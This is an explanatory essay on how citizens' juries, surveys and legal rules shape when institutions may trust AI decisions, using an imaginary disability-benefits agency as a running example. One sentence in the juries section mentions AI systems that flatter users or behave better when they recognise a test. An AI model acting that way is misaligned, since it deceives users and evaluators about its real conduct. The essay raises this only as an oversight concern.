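Even after a well-run trial, the imaginary benefits agency must decide how many wrongful denials are tolerable and whether a claimant may receive a verdict that nobody can explain. Its statisticians can't make these choices. Universities, public bodies and AI companies have put such questions to groups of ordinary residents, who had far more time and information than people answering an opinion survey.

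### How citizens' juries and deliberative polls work

A citizens' jury is a small group of residents brought together to deliberate on a question. The Jefferson Center, an American organisation, developed the method in the 1970s. Organisers usually recruit people who match the population in age, education and so on, and they screen out anyone with a stake in the answer. Over several days, the jurors hear and question expert witnesses, discuss the evidence in small groups, and then vote or write a report. The commissioning body ought to reply in public, saying which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others. A citizens' assembly works in much the same way but is usually larger.

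A deliberative poll measures how opinions change with deliberation. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s, and *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the steps. Organisers poll a random, representative sample, give participants balanced reading, bring them together in small groups, let them question experts who disagree with one another, and then poll them again. Average opinions often shift substantially, and political opponents can move closer together on complex policy questions.

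Opinions also shift for other reasons, such as a scandal in the news, so good polls include a control group. When the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) polled 319 Americans about AI wearables, a control group completed the before and after surveys but did not deliberate. Suppose the benefits agency ran a poll like this, and support for its system rose from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 46% in the control group. Deliberation would account for about nine points of the 15-point increase among participants.

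### The English juries on accuracy and explanation

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The jurors considered a problem close to the agency's, whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The organisers chose 36 of 451 applicants, 18 for each city, and paid them £500 for five days. They matched the jurors to the census and, as far as they could, to the national spread of opinion about automation. An independent panel of three people checked the materials for bias towards either answer.

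The jurors compared three imaginary systems in four scenarios. System A was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully. System B was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

| Scenario | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
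| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Predicting whether an offender will reoffend | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, the jurors thought accuracy would save lives and waste fewer kidneys. One juror compared a kidney match to a lottery win, since the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. In the recruitment scenario, they doubted there was a single best candidate and thought a rejected applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. They debated the criminal justice scenario most passionately. Many thought the data was likely to be biased, and they wanted officers to be able to discuss the decision with the offender.

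The lottery comparison fits the patient who gets the kidney much better than the one who doesn't. If an agency refuses a disability claim, the claimant needs to know why before she can appeal. She is therefore more like the rejected job applicant than the stroke patient, even though her file is full of medical evidence. The agency couldn't cite the votes on the medical cases as public approval for unexplained denials.

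The juries also show that people's answers to a general question can be a poor guide to their specific choices. Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate. Yet in each medical scenario, at least 31 chose the system that did not explain its decisions. The questions differ too much to establish that jurors changed their minds.

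The design may have pushed the medical votes towards accuracy. The witnesses in those scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two scenarios, the jurors heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from any rejected applicants or offenders. The organisers also invented the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice. Nobody has to choose between accuracy and transparency when a transparent model performs just as well, as Cynthia Rudin thinks it often can.

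### How later groups' views changed

A jury in Ireland may not have disagreed much with the English jurors about medicine, though its conclusion seems at first to be the opposite. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) describes 24 people who met between September and December 2024 and made 25 recommendations, based on their belief that AI in healthcare should always work alongside humans. The English jurors never had to choose between an AI working alone and the same AI with a doctor, and some of them expected doctors to deliver the news and answer questions whichever system was chosen.

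In November 2025 a Swiss assembly considered AI more broadly. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who completed a questionnaire, 177 were willing and available to attend for four days. The organisers chose 40 of them by a lottery weighted so that the group would resemble the population. The members spent the first weekend hearing from experts and politicians and choosing issues, and the second drafting proposals.

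The assembly's 20 proposals included a federal office for AI and an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance. Participants opposed letting AI make decisions in their place, and summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". They also wanted everyone to remain free not to use AI. Even so, they reported becoming more favourable to AI, on average, during the process.

That assembly had no control group and relied on participants' own accounts of changing their minds. A Norwegian deliberative poll provides stronger evidence, and its topics were closer to the benefits agency's work. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) compared participants with a control group before and after the participants discussed using AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. Overall, participants became more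 supportive of these uses of AI as they learned about them.

The same result might not appear elsewhere. A separate analysis of a Norwegian welfare case, *Exploring citizens’ stances on AI in public services*, identifies three factors behind favourable views of AI: high trust in government, confidence in human oversight, and a balance between individual and collective needs. Australians who received false debts from Robodebt would have good reason to respond differently. Arnesen, Tai and Serban note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that it is still unclear how much the effect varies between demographic groups.

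Support for AI can also rise without trust becoming better calibrated. Participants may have learned that their fears were exaggerated, or they may have been swayed by a weekend with experts who liked the technology. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving some groups accurate evidence about a good system and others accurate evidence about a poor one. At the benefits agency, one group would study the physical claims, which the system handles well, and another would study the psychiatric claims, which the staff handle better. If support rose equally in both groups, the deliberation would be promoting AI rather than informing people about it.

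### What opinion surveys measure instead

Surveys reach many more people, but their questions are often too general to guide a trust norm. For example, Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) reproduces an Ipsos question about whether people trust AI not to discriminate against any group. Respondents have to imagine which AI is meant, what it is doing, and what its record is. Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* is better because it names the kinds of decision, but people's discomfort with a type of system doesn't show what evidence would reduce it.

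Leaving out an option's drawbacks can completely change how people answer. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred AI that could explain itself, but the physicians weren't asked how much accuracy they would give up for the explanation.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs Global Dialogues, which are something between a survey and a deliberation. In each round, about a thousand people answer questions about AI and give their reasons through an AI-supported interface. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that 55% trusted chatbots while about 34% trusted the companies that make them.

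Only 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives, so the 58% does not amount to permission for AI to govern. People may rank a chatbot above a politician simply because they think badly of politicians. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* overstates its findings when it attributes the 37%'s view to the global public.

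Questions about specific behaviour produced more useful answers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten people preferred systems that ask permission in high-stakes situations, even if asking makes the systems slower. Among those who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made a mistake. These findings fit what the Swiss and Irish groups concluded after days of discussion, which suggests that the wish for human control is not just a first reaction.

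The gap between trust in chatbots and trust in their makers is harder to interpret. In the Swiss survey, only 10% had high trust in technology companies such as Google and OpenAI to develop AI responsibly, but 70% had used ChatGPT or a similar assistant in the past year. A company can change its chatbot's behaviour overnight, so people who trust the chatbot are also relying on the company, whether or not they realise it.

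Information alone seems to do little to change people's trust in AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study in which general information about AI ethics had little effect on citizens' trust, which was better predicted by their existing views on privacy, government and AI. The Norwegian poll may have had more effect because participants discussed particular uses, questioned experts and heard one another's reasons, but nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

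### Asking opponents what would convince them

Finnveden proposes surveying different groups about what would lead them to trust an AI system. He would write plausible stories about how AI might develop and show them to people in government, AI researchers, and randomly chosen Democrats and Republicans. Respondents would say how trustworthy the systems in each story seemed and what information they would use to decide. The survey could vary the developer's training method, the system's test scores, or who had endorsed its truthfulness.

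Such a survey could show the two parties that disagree about reassessing disability claimants which terms both would accept. One party's voters might want proof that the tool predicts employment correctly, while the other's might want a disability charity to choose the data. The parties could then write both conditions into their pact before anyone ran the tool. If one side's voters said no evidence would convince them, the parties would learn this before paying for the tests.

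Finnveden warns that people will struggle to predict what they would think in situations that a survey can describe only roughly. Their reactions would also depend on how other people react. A voter may sincerely say she would accept a verdict from an audited tool, then reject it once her party's leaders call the audit a fraud. Finnveden therefore recommends treating survey answers with scepticism.

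Researchers could rely less on people's predictions about themselves by randomly varying one detail at a time. If half the respondents read that a conservative institute audited the tool and half read that a university did, the difference in their answers would show how much the auditor mattered, even if everyone claimed to care only about accuracy. That still wouldn't capture the party leaders' reaction. Finnveden thinks the most effective check by far is to put a proposal into practice, and suggests meanwhile showing outsiders very concrete proposals and revising them in response. The agency could do this by publishing its draft norm and running a small trial under it, with claimants' groups watching.

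### Small groups, sponsors and ignored reports

With so few participants, chance can easily change a result. In the recruitment scenario, 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose System B, while Manchester's jurors split equally among the three systems. Larger exercises have the same problem when they examine a single region. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's proposals for regulating decision-making algorithms. The Colorado control group had 67 members. If researchers simply compared the two Colorado groups' answers after the deliberation, a difference of up to about 18 percentage points could be due to chance.

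A small sample matters less when the result is lopsided. Of the 36 English jurors, 31 supported the unexplained stroke system. If they had been a random sample, that would put public support between 71% and 94%, a clear majority even at the bottom of the range. The real uncertainty is greater, because the jurors weren't a random sample and had influenced one another for days. But an agency can learn a lot from a jury's reasons without knowing exactly how many people share them.

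Relying on volunteers is a harder problem, because only 2.5% of the Swiss addresses yielded someone willing and able to attend. The volunteers were more educated and less right-wing than the survey's respondents, and the weighted lottery only partly corrected this. But the alternatives can be worse. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) points out that town halls and public hearings favour confident speakers with time to spare.

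Everyone who didn't take part in a deliberation also has to accept its conclusion. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests publicising the participants' reasons as well as their conclusions, since arguments that persuaded a representative group should carry some weight with the wider public. This is less likely to persuade people who suspect that the organisers chose the arguments.

In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, were cautious about medical and financial uses but more open to them if the user had to give final approval. Academics and civil-society groups had checked the briefing materials for balance. But according to Meta's *2025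 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. People who answer those questions will produce a list of safeguards, and may never discuss whether a company should release the product at all.

Public sponsors have interests too. The EPFL AI Center organised the Swiss assembly and helped to fund it, and one of its professors gave expert presentations on both of the first two days. In one of their proposals, the participants called for lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of who should receive it. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject can't easily tell what a briefing has left out. Hantula, Vahti and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Epistemic rights in the age of artificial intelligence* that technology companies hold so much of the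 relevant information that everyone else's deliberation suffers. The English juries' independent panel is a good safeguard for the materials, but it would be a better one if the panel or the jurors could change the question.

It is also hard for people to judge systems they have never seen. The English juries met more than three years before ChatGPT was released, so their organisers described properties a system might have, such as being more accurate than an expert and giving no reasons. Those descriptions are still useful. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research also began with a committee that considered experiments nobody could yet perform. However, jurors can weigh only the properties that organisers think to describe. In 2019, few would have included a system that flatters its users or behaves better when it recognises a test. A public body could reconvene a jury every few years,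 or whenever tests reveal a new kind of failure.

Many reports have no visible effect. The English juries had more effect than most, because Britain's data-protection regulator helped fund them and their findings informed the guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute. The Swiss proposals are only a basis for later debate. In Finland, Sitra's *Summary* of an online discussion about AI in public services records a promise to share the results with decision-makers, but this did not commit them to respond. Irish politicians are still asking for a national citizens' assembly on AI. A parliamentary committee called for one in its first interim report, as RTÉ reported, and again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

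A commissioning body shouldn't have to obey 40 unelected people, but it can commit beforehand to accept or reject each of their recommendations, with reasons, by a deadline. If the benefits agency did this, claimants could see which recommendations it had rejected and ask their representatives to take the matter up.

### Using AI to run the deliberation

Deliberation takes a lot of people's time, and organisers hope that AI can reduce this. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) lists experiments in which language models summarised discussions, combined opinions into statements that more people would support, or represented individuals' judgements. The Stanford lab's forum on AI agents used an AI-assisted platform.

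One well-known tool is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in 2024. British participants each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each participant would rank them, and presented the one likely to win the most support. The participants criticised this statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time.

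A statement that most people like can leave out the most useful point. Suppose 14 of 18 jurors approve of the agency's system and four object that it misjudges psychiatric claims. A summary written to please the whole group might drop the objection, even though it is the only point that would improve the rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) therefore lists protection for minority voices among the safeguards such tools need, along with transparent algorithms, outside safety standards and open-source platforms.

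Using AI to help run a deliberation about trusting AI can skew who takes part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports an experiment in which people were less willing to join a deliberation, and expected it to be of lower quality, if they learned that AI would help to run it. The effect varied with their attitudes to AI. Suppose half the public distrusts AI, and an AI facilitator halves those people's willingness to take part without affecting anyone else's. Sceptics would then make up only a third of the volunteers, and the group would seem more trusting of AI than the public is. Organisers could correct the imbalance by considering prior attitudes when selecting participants, as the English juries did, or avoid it by using human facilitators. The Swiss assembly deliberated without AI.

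*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) explores having AI agents deliberate about AI policy on people's behalf. This could include the views of people who have no time to take part themselves. But a report from such agents on how far to trust AI would be of little use to anyone who didn't already trust the agents to represent them.

### Which parts of the norm people have discussed

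These groups have expressed clear views on some parts of a trust norm and hardly touched others.

| Part of the norm | What participants said | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | English jurors treated medicine differently from recruitment and justice. The forum on agents preferred low-risk tasks. | Where disability claims belong |
| Evidence required | The Swiss assembly wanted an independent audit body. | How many errors are acceptable, and who picks the test cases |
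| Weight | The Irish jury wanted AI alongside humans, and the Swiss opposed letting it decide. | What to do when a more accurate system disagrees with an expert |
| Override | The forum on agents wanted users to give final approval. | Whether staff have the time and freedom to say no |
| Who answers for errors | English jurors asked who would be responsible for a fatal misdiagnosis. Most people in the Global Dialogues held the builders mainly accountable. | How to divide responsibility between vendor and agency |
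| What ends the permission | The Swiss assembly wanted continuing assessment of AI strategies. | Which error rate, date or update should end a system's use |

The open questions are more technical, but several depend on values that a jury could discuss. Van der Veer and colleagues say that juries are particularly effective where a question involves a trade-off between values. The agency could ask a jury how many wrongful grants it should accept to prevent one wrongful denial. Jurors could hear from a claimant who lost her income for a year, a taxpayer, and an examiner who has made both mistakes. They could also set the largest increase in wrongful denials the trial may allow, as long as they do so before the agency sees the results.

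## Legal rules on relying on machine judgements

Legislatures and courts have already written trust norms for some machine judgements. Some laws forbid organisations from relying on a machine alone, and others require a person to make the decision. Rules of evidence set a standard that a machine's output must meet before a court may admit it, and a few laws let the people affected contest the result. If the imaginary benefits agency were in Germany, several of these rules would apply to it together.

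### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Health data has tighter limits, so for the German agency's system to decide disability claims alone, the agency would need either each claimant's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

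European data protection authorities say that an organisation can't escape the rule by having an employee sign whatever the machine returns, and that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts have sometimes enforced this. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers for suspected fraud was little more than symbolic.

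The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Under SCHUFA's reading, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender didn't know how the score worked.

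By the same reasoning, if the agency's examiners nearly always follow the system, a court could treat the system's verdict as the decision, even if an examiner signs the letter. Frequent agreement doesn't prove deference, since accurate systems and careful examiners will often agree anyway, but the agency can work out how much agreement to expect. On physical claims, the system is right 96% of the time and the examiners 85%. If their errors are independent, they should agree on about 82% of claims. If they agree on 99%, the examiners are probably deferring.

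Governments have started to loosen the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with one that generally permits fully automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention. The new version keeps stricter limits for sensitive information such as health data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the EU's version as a list of permitted uses, which would let a company automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

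### Contesting a score without seeing how it works

In the United States, Eric Loomis challenged the use of a secret scoring method in his sentencing. He had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a 2013 drive-by shooting. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the assessment when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, because the company treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret and he couldn't check whether the scores were accurate.

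In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis, who had challenged the use of a risk score at his sentencing. It reasoned that he could check the score's inputs, which were his own answers and his criminal record, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that include the scores must warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about bias against minority offenders.

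The chief justice wrote separately that judges could consider COMPAS but not rely on it. An outsider can hardly verify whether a judge has observed that distinction. A judge who has read "high risk" can give full, independent reasons for a sentence he would not otherwise have imposed, perhaps without noticing the score's influence. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that the warnings were unlikely to help much, because they don't specify how serious the criticisms are or how far to discount the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case that year, so the Wisconsin decision stands.

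European law now entitles people to more information about how they were judged. In a case about the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the scoring firm had to explain, in intelligible terms, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests. Loomis could have used a ruling like this to ask whether his score would have been lower if he had been older when first arrested.

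### A proposed American rule on machine evidence

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party offering expert testimony to show that it will help the judge or jury, that it rests on sufficient facts, and that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably. These requirements cover any AI tool the expert used, but they don't clearly apply if nobody testifies as an expert. Suppose prosecutors accuse a claimant of defrauding the benefits agency, and their evidence is the AI system's finding that her medical history is false. A clerk who ran the system could present that finding in court without knowing how the system works.

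Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. Daniel Capra, a law professor at Fordham, drafted it as reporter to the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025). The published draft applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. It exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting; the public could comment from August 2025 until February 2026.

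The committee's chair, the federal judge Jesse Furman, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the committee held two hearings and received 59 written comments by the deadline. Only three comments supported the rule without reservation, while 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Many objected to the term "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it includes a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that courts would start demanding proof of reliability for ordinary location data and surveillance footage. Others worried about the price of experts, which a large company can afford more easily than an injured customer. Some critics feared that the rule would backfire by giving parties a recognised way to present AI conclusions without an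 expert.

Another group thought the rule was premature. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department sent a letter predicting "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation." The department also told the committee that existing rules already let judges demand experts. A witness in the January hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert. Federal public defenders disagreed, saying they already saw such evidence in their cases. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also thought the problem already existed.

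The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that there is no problem. A defence lawyer who doesn't realise that a conclusion came from an AI won't object to it, and without an objection a judge has no reason to write an opinion about it. The Horizon prosecutions also looked routine for years.

Capra's revised draft addressed much of the criticism. It refers to "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires notice to the other side. It normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a court accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note suggests that judges ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether tests covered circumstances similar to the case. The vendor's average of 92% would therefore be weak support for a finding about a psychiatric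 claim. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the result, though validation studies showing a low error rate could justify admitting it.

In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technologists and practising lawyers before publishing the revision. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect. At the meeting in Boston on 15 October, panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary software use, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). In an example the committee had already discussed, a program that copies a phone's contents probably needs no expert, while one that analyses them to identify the key contacts does the work of an analyst. Many products do both. By 3 November officials were "inching toward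 mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026).

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, suggests a different solution in an article that Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) summarises. A witness generally can't repeat in court what another person told her, because that is hearsay, but no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing hearsay rules to decide which to admit. One advantage is that judges apply those rules every day. But he would still need to define AI, and Furman's committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker.

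Ontario has moved faster. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee consulted lawyers in 2025 and has since sent proposed rules to the attorney general. The rules would require parties to disclose the AI system they used, how its developer trained it, and their prompts. The Toronto Lawyers' Association objected, like the US Justice Department, that existing law was sufficient.

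### Decisions reserved for people

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

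People can know about a bias and still fail to resist it. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, and that it affected experts and teams as well as novices. Article 14 is more concrete about systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This safeguard works better if the second person doesn't know what the first concluded.

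These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

Judges have mostly received guidance instead of binding rules. The October 2025 guidance for England and Wales accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text, but advises against using chatbots for legal analysis or for research that the judge can't verify. Judges remain personally responsible for what they issue. The July 2025 interim guidance for US federal courts warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. That month, two federal judges withdrew orders containing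 serious errors, and both later told the Senate that members of their staff had used AI to draft them.

The line between using AI for research and using it to decide a case is not always obvious. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" and discussed their answers in a separate opinion. The answers didn't determine the outcome, and he published his questions so readers could judge for themselves. A British judge has also told expert witnesses to be transparent about using AI, as a recent Civil Justice Council report recommended, according to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026).

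Nuclear powers have made political commitments to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The agreement between Biden and Xi is narrower, because it doesn't mention the information that leaders receive. Under it, a president might personally order a launch based on an AI's judgement that missiles are on their way. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. A commitment that covered only the launch order would not have protected his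 role. None of these statements is enforceable, and no outsider can inspect the command systems to check whether a government is complying.

### Whether people can do the overseeing

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people often can't do this. They defer to bad recommendations, override good ones, and have trouble telling the two apart. Oversight rules can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and by letting its vendor and the officials who chose it blame the employee who failed to catch its mistakes.

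Discretion can also introduce unfairness. Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received risk scores and a recommended default. For moderate-risk defendants, the default was release without cash bail, and judges were more likely to override it for black defendants than for similar white defendants.

Other evidence is more encouraging. In 2020 De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made the tool show wrong scores for some families. The workers were less likely to follow its recommendation in those cases, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. But they could look up other information about the family and had experience of making such decisions, advantages that an examiner who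 reads only the system's summary lacks.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price give a different reply to critics of human oversight in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They point out that a person may be there to correct errors, but also to keep a service going when the system fails, to treat people with dignity, to take responsibility, or to slow things down. Someone who is useless at spotting errors might still do one of the other jobs well. For example, a claimant may reasonably want a person to hear her out, even if this makes the decision no more accurate. The reply works only if lawmakers specify which job the person is meant to do. Article 14's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it mostly fails to achieve that aim if overseers can't catch errors.

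Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would review this justification before the agency could deploy the system. This would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to rely on the machine, as Rule 707 would in court.

Airport scanners occasionally insert a fake image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag to test whether the operator notices. The benefits agency could test its examiners in the same way, by planting wrong verdicts in 200 physical claims and correcting any the examiners missed before sending out decisions. If they caught 60, or 30%, they would presumably catch about 960 of the system's 3,200 real errors on such claims each year and let 2,240 through, each with an examiner's signature. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or the test would measure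 how well examiners spot obvious fakes.

### Whether early rules have held

France wrote one of the oldest of these rules in 1978, after a public outcry over a plan to link government databases. The rule barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality, and barred public bodies and companies from basing one solely on such a profile. A similar limit entered EU law in 1995 and later became Article 22 of the GDPR.

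| Rule | Made before or after the systems were in use | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| French law of 1978 | Before | The bar on courts remains, but France loosened the limits on public bodies in 2018 |
| *State v. Loomis* | After, with the scores already in sentencing reports | Still stands |
| AI Act, Article 14 | After for risk scores, before for many newer systems | Postponed by at least 16 months before it applied |
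| US guidance to judges | After staff had begun using chatbots | Interim |
| Proposed Rule 707 | Before most of the cases it is meant for | Unfinished after three years of study |
| Nuclear statements | Before any known use of AI to decide on a launch | Leaders affirmed the principle again in 2024, but nobody can verify it |

The early rules have survived in law better than one might expect, partly because they had so little practical effect. Almost nobody enforced the 1995 limit, and the Court of Justice didn't interpret its successor, Article 22, until the SCHUFA judgment, 28 years after the EU adopted the original limit. The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 after SCHUFA had made it more demanding, much as the 14-day limit on embryo research came under pressure once it began to restrict researchers. Britain's government, though, was already consulting on relaxing its own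 version in 2021, before the judgment.

*Loomis* has the opposite weakness, because Wisconsin was already using the tool when the court considered it. The court responded by requiring warnings to accompany the scores. A court ruling on one defendant's sentence cannot easily order a statewide trial of the scores, but the state could have run one before giving them to judges.

The older European rules have also been easier to apply to new technology because they refer to automated decisions about a person. A court can apply Article 22 to a 1990s credit formula or a language model without asking whether either is "AI". Rule 707's drafters tried to regulate a technology and struggled to define it. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggests regulating "computer-generated conclusions", which might work better because the rule would apply to what the computer does, whatever kind of software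 it runs.

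## Institutions proposed to certify, review and withdraw trust

Nobody at the imaginary benefits agency understands how its system reaches a decision, and the vendor's engineers don't fully understand it either. The director therefore needs some other reason to trust it, such as oversight by a body that tests the system, publishes the results and can have it switched off. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such oversight can replace understanding.

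### Whether somebody has to understand the system

A large study may need geneticists, statisticians and programmers, none of whom could check all of it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a widely accepted account of such collaboration, which she calls the "necessary trust view". It holds that scientists have to trust colleagues whose work they can't check. This trust is more than reliance because, in the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction, people we trust can betray us and not just disappoint us. Research communities reduce this risk through training, peer review and records that let others examine the work later.

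Ordinary instruments fit this account. A biologist who can't explain her microscope trusts the engineers who built it, because they understand it and can answer for their choices. Koskinen argues that opaque AI doesn't allow this kind of trust, because even its developers don't understand it as those engineers understand the microscope. If a model sorts images for a study, the sorting may involve value judgements for which nobody can take informed responsibility. She gives the example of a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that made image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster, for reasons that were not entirely clear.

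In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) replies to Koskinen that people can take responsibility for things they don't fully understand. Parents can't explain everything a three-year-old does, yet the law commonly holds them liable for damage the child causes. Researchers don't fully know how their own minds reach conclusions either, so Koskinen's standard would rule out trusting any scientist. In his view, scientists and their AI tools earn trust by following institutional norms, and independent auditors could check that developers do the same. He also worries that her argument gives developers an excuse for faults in their products.

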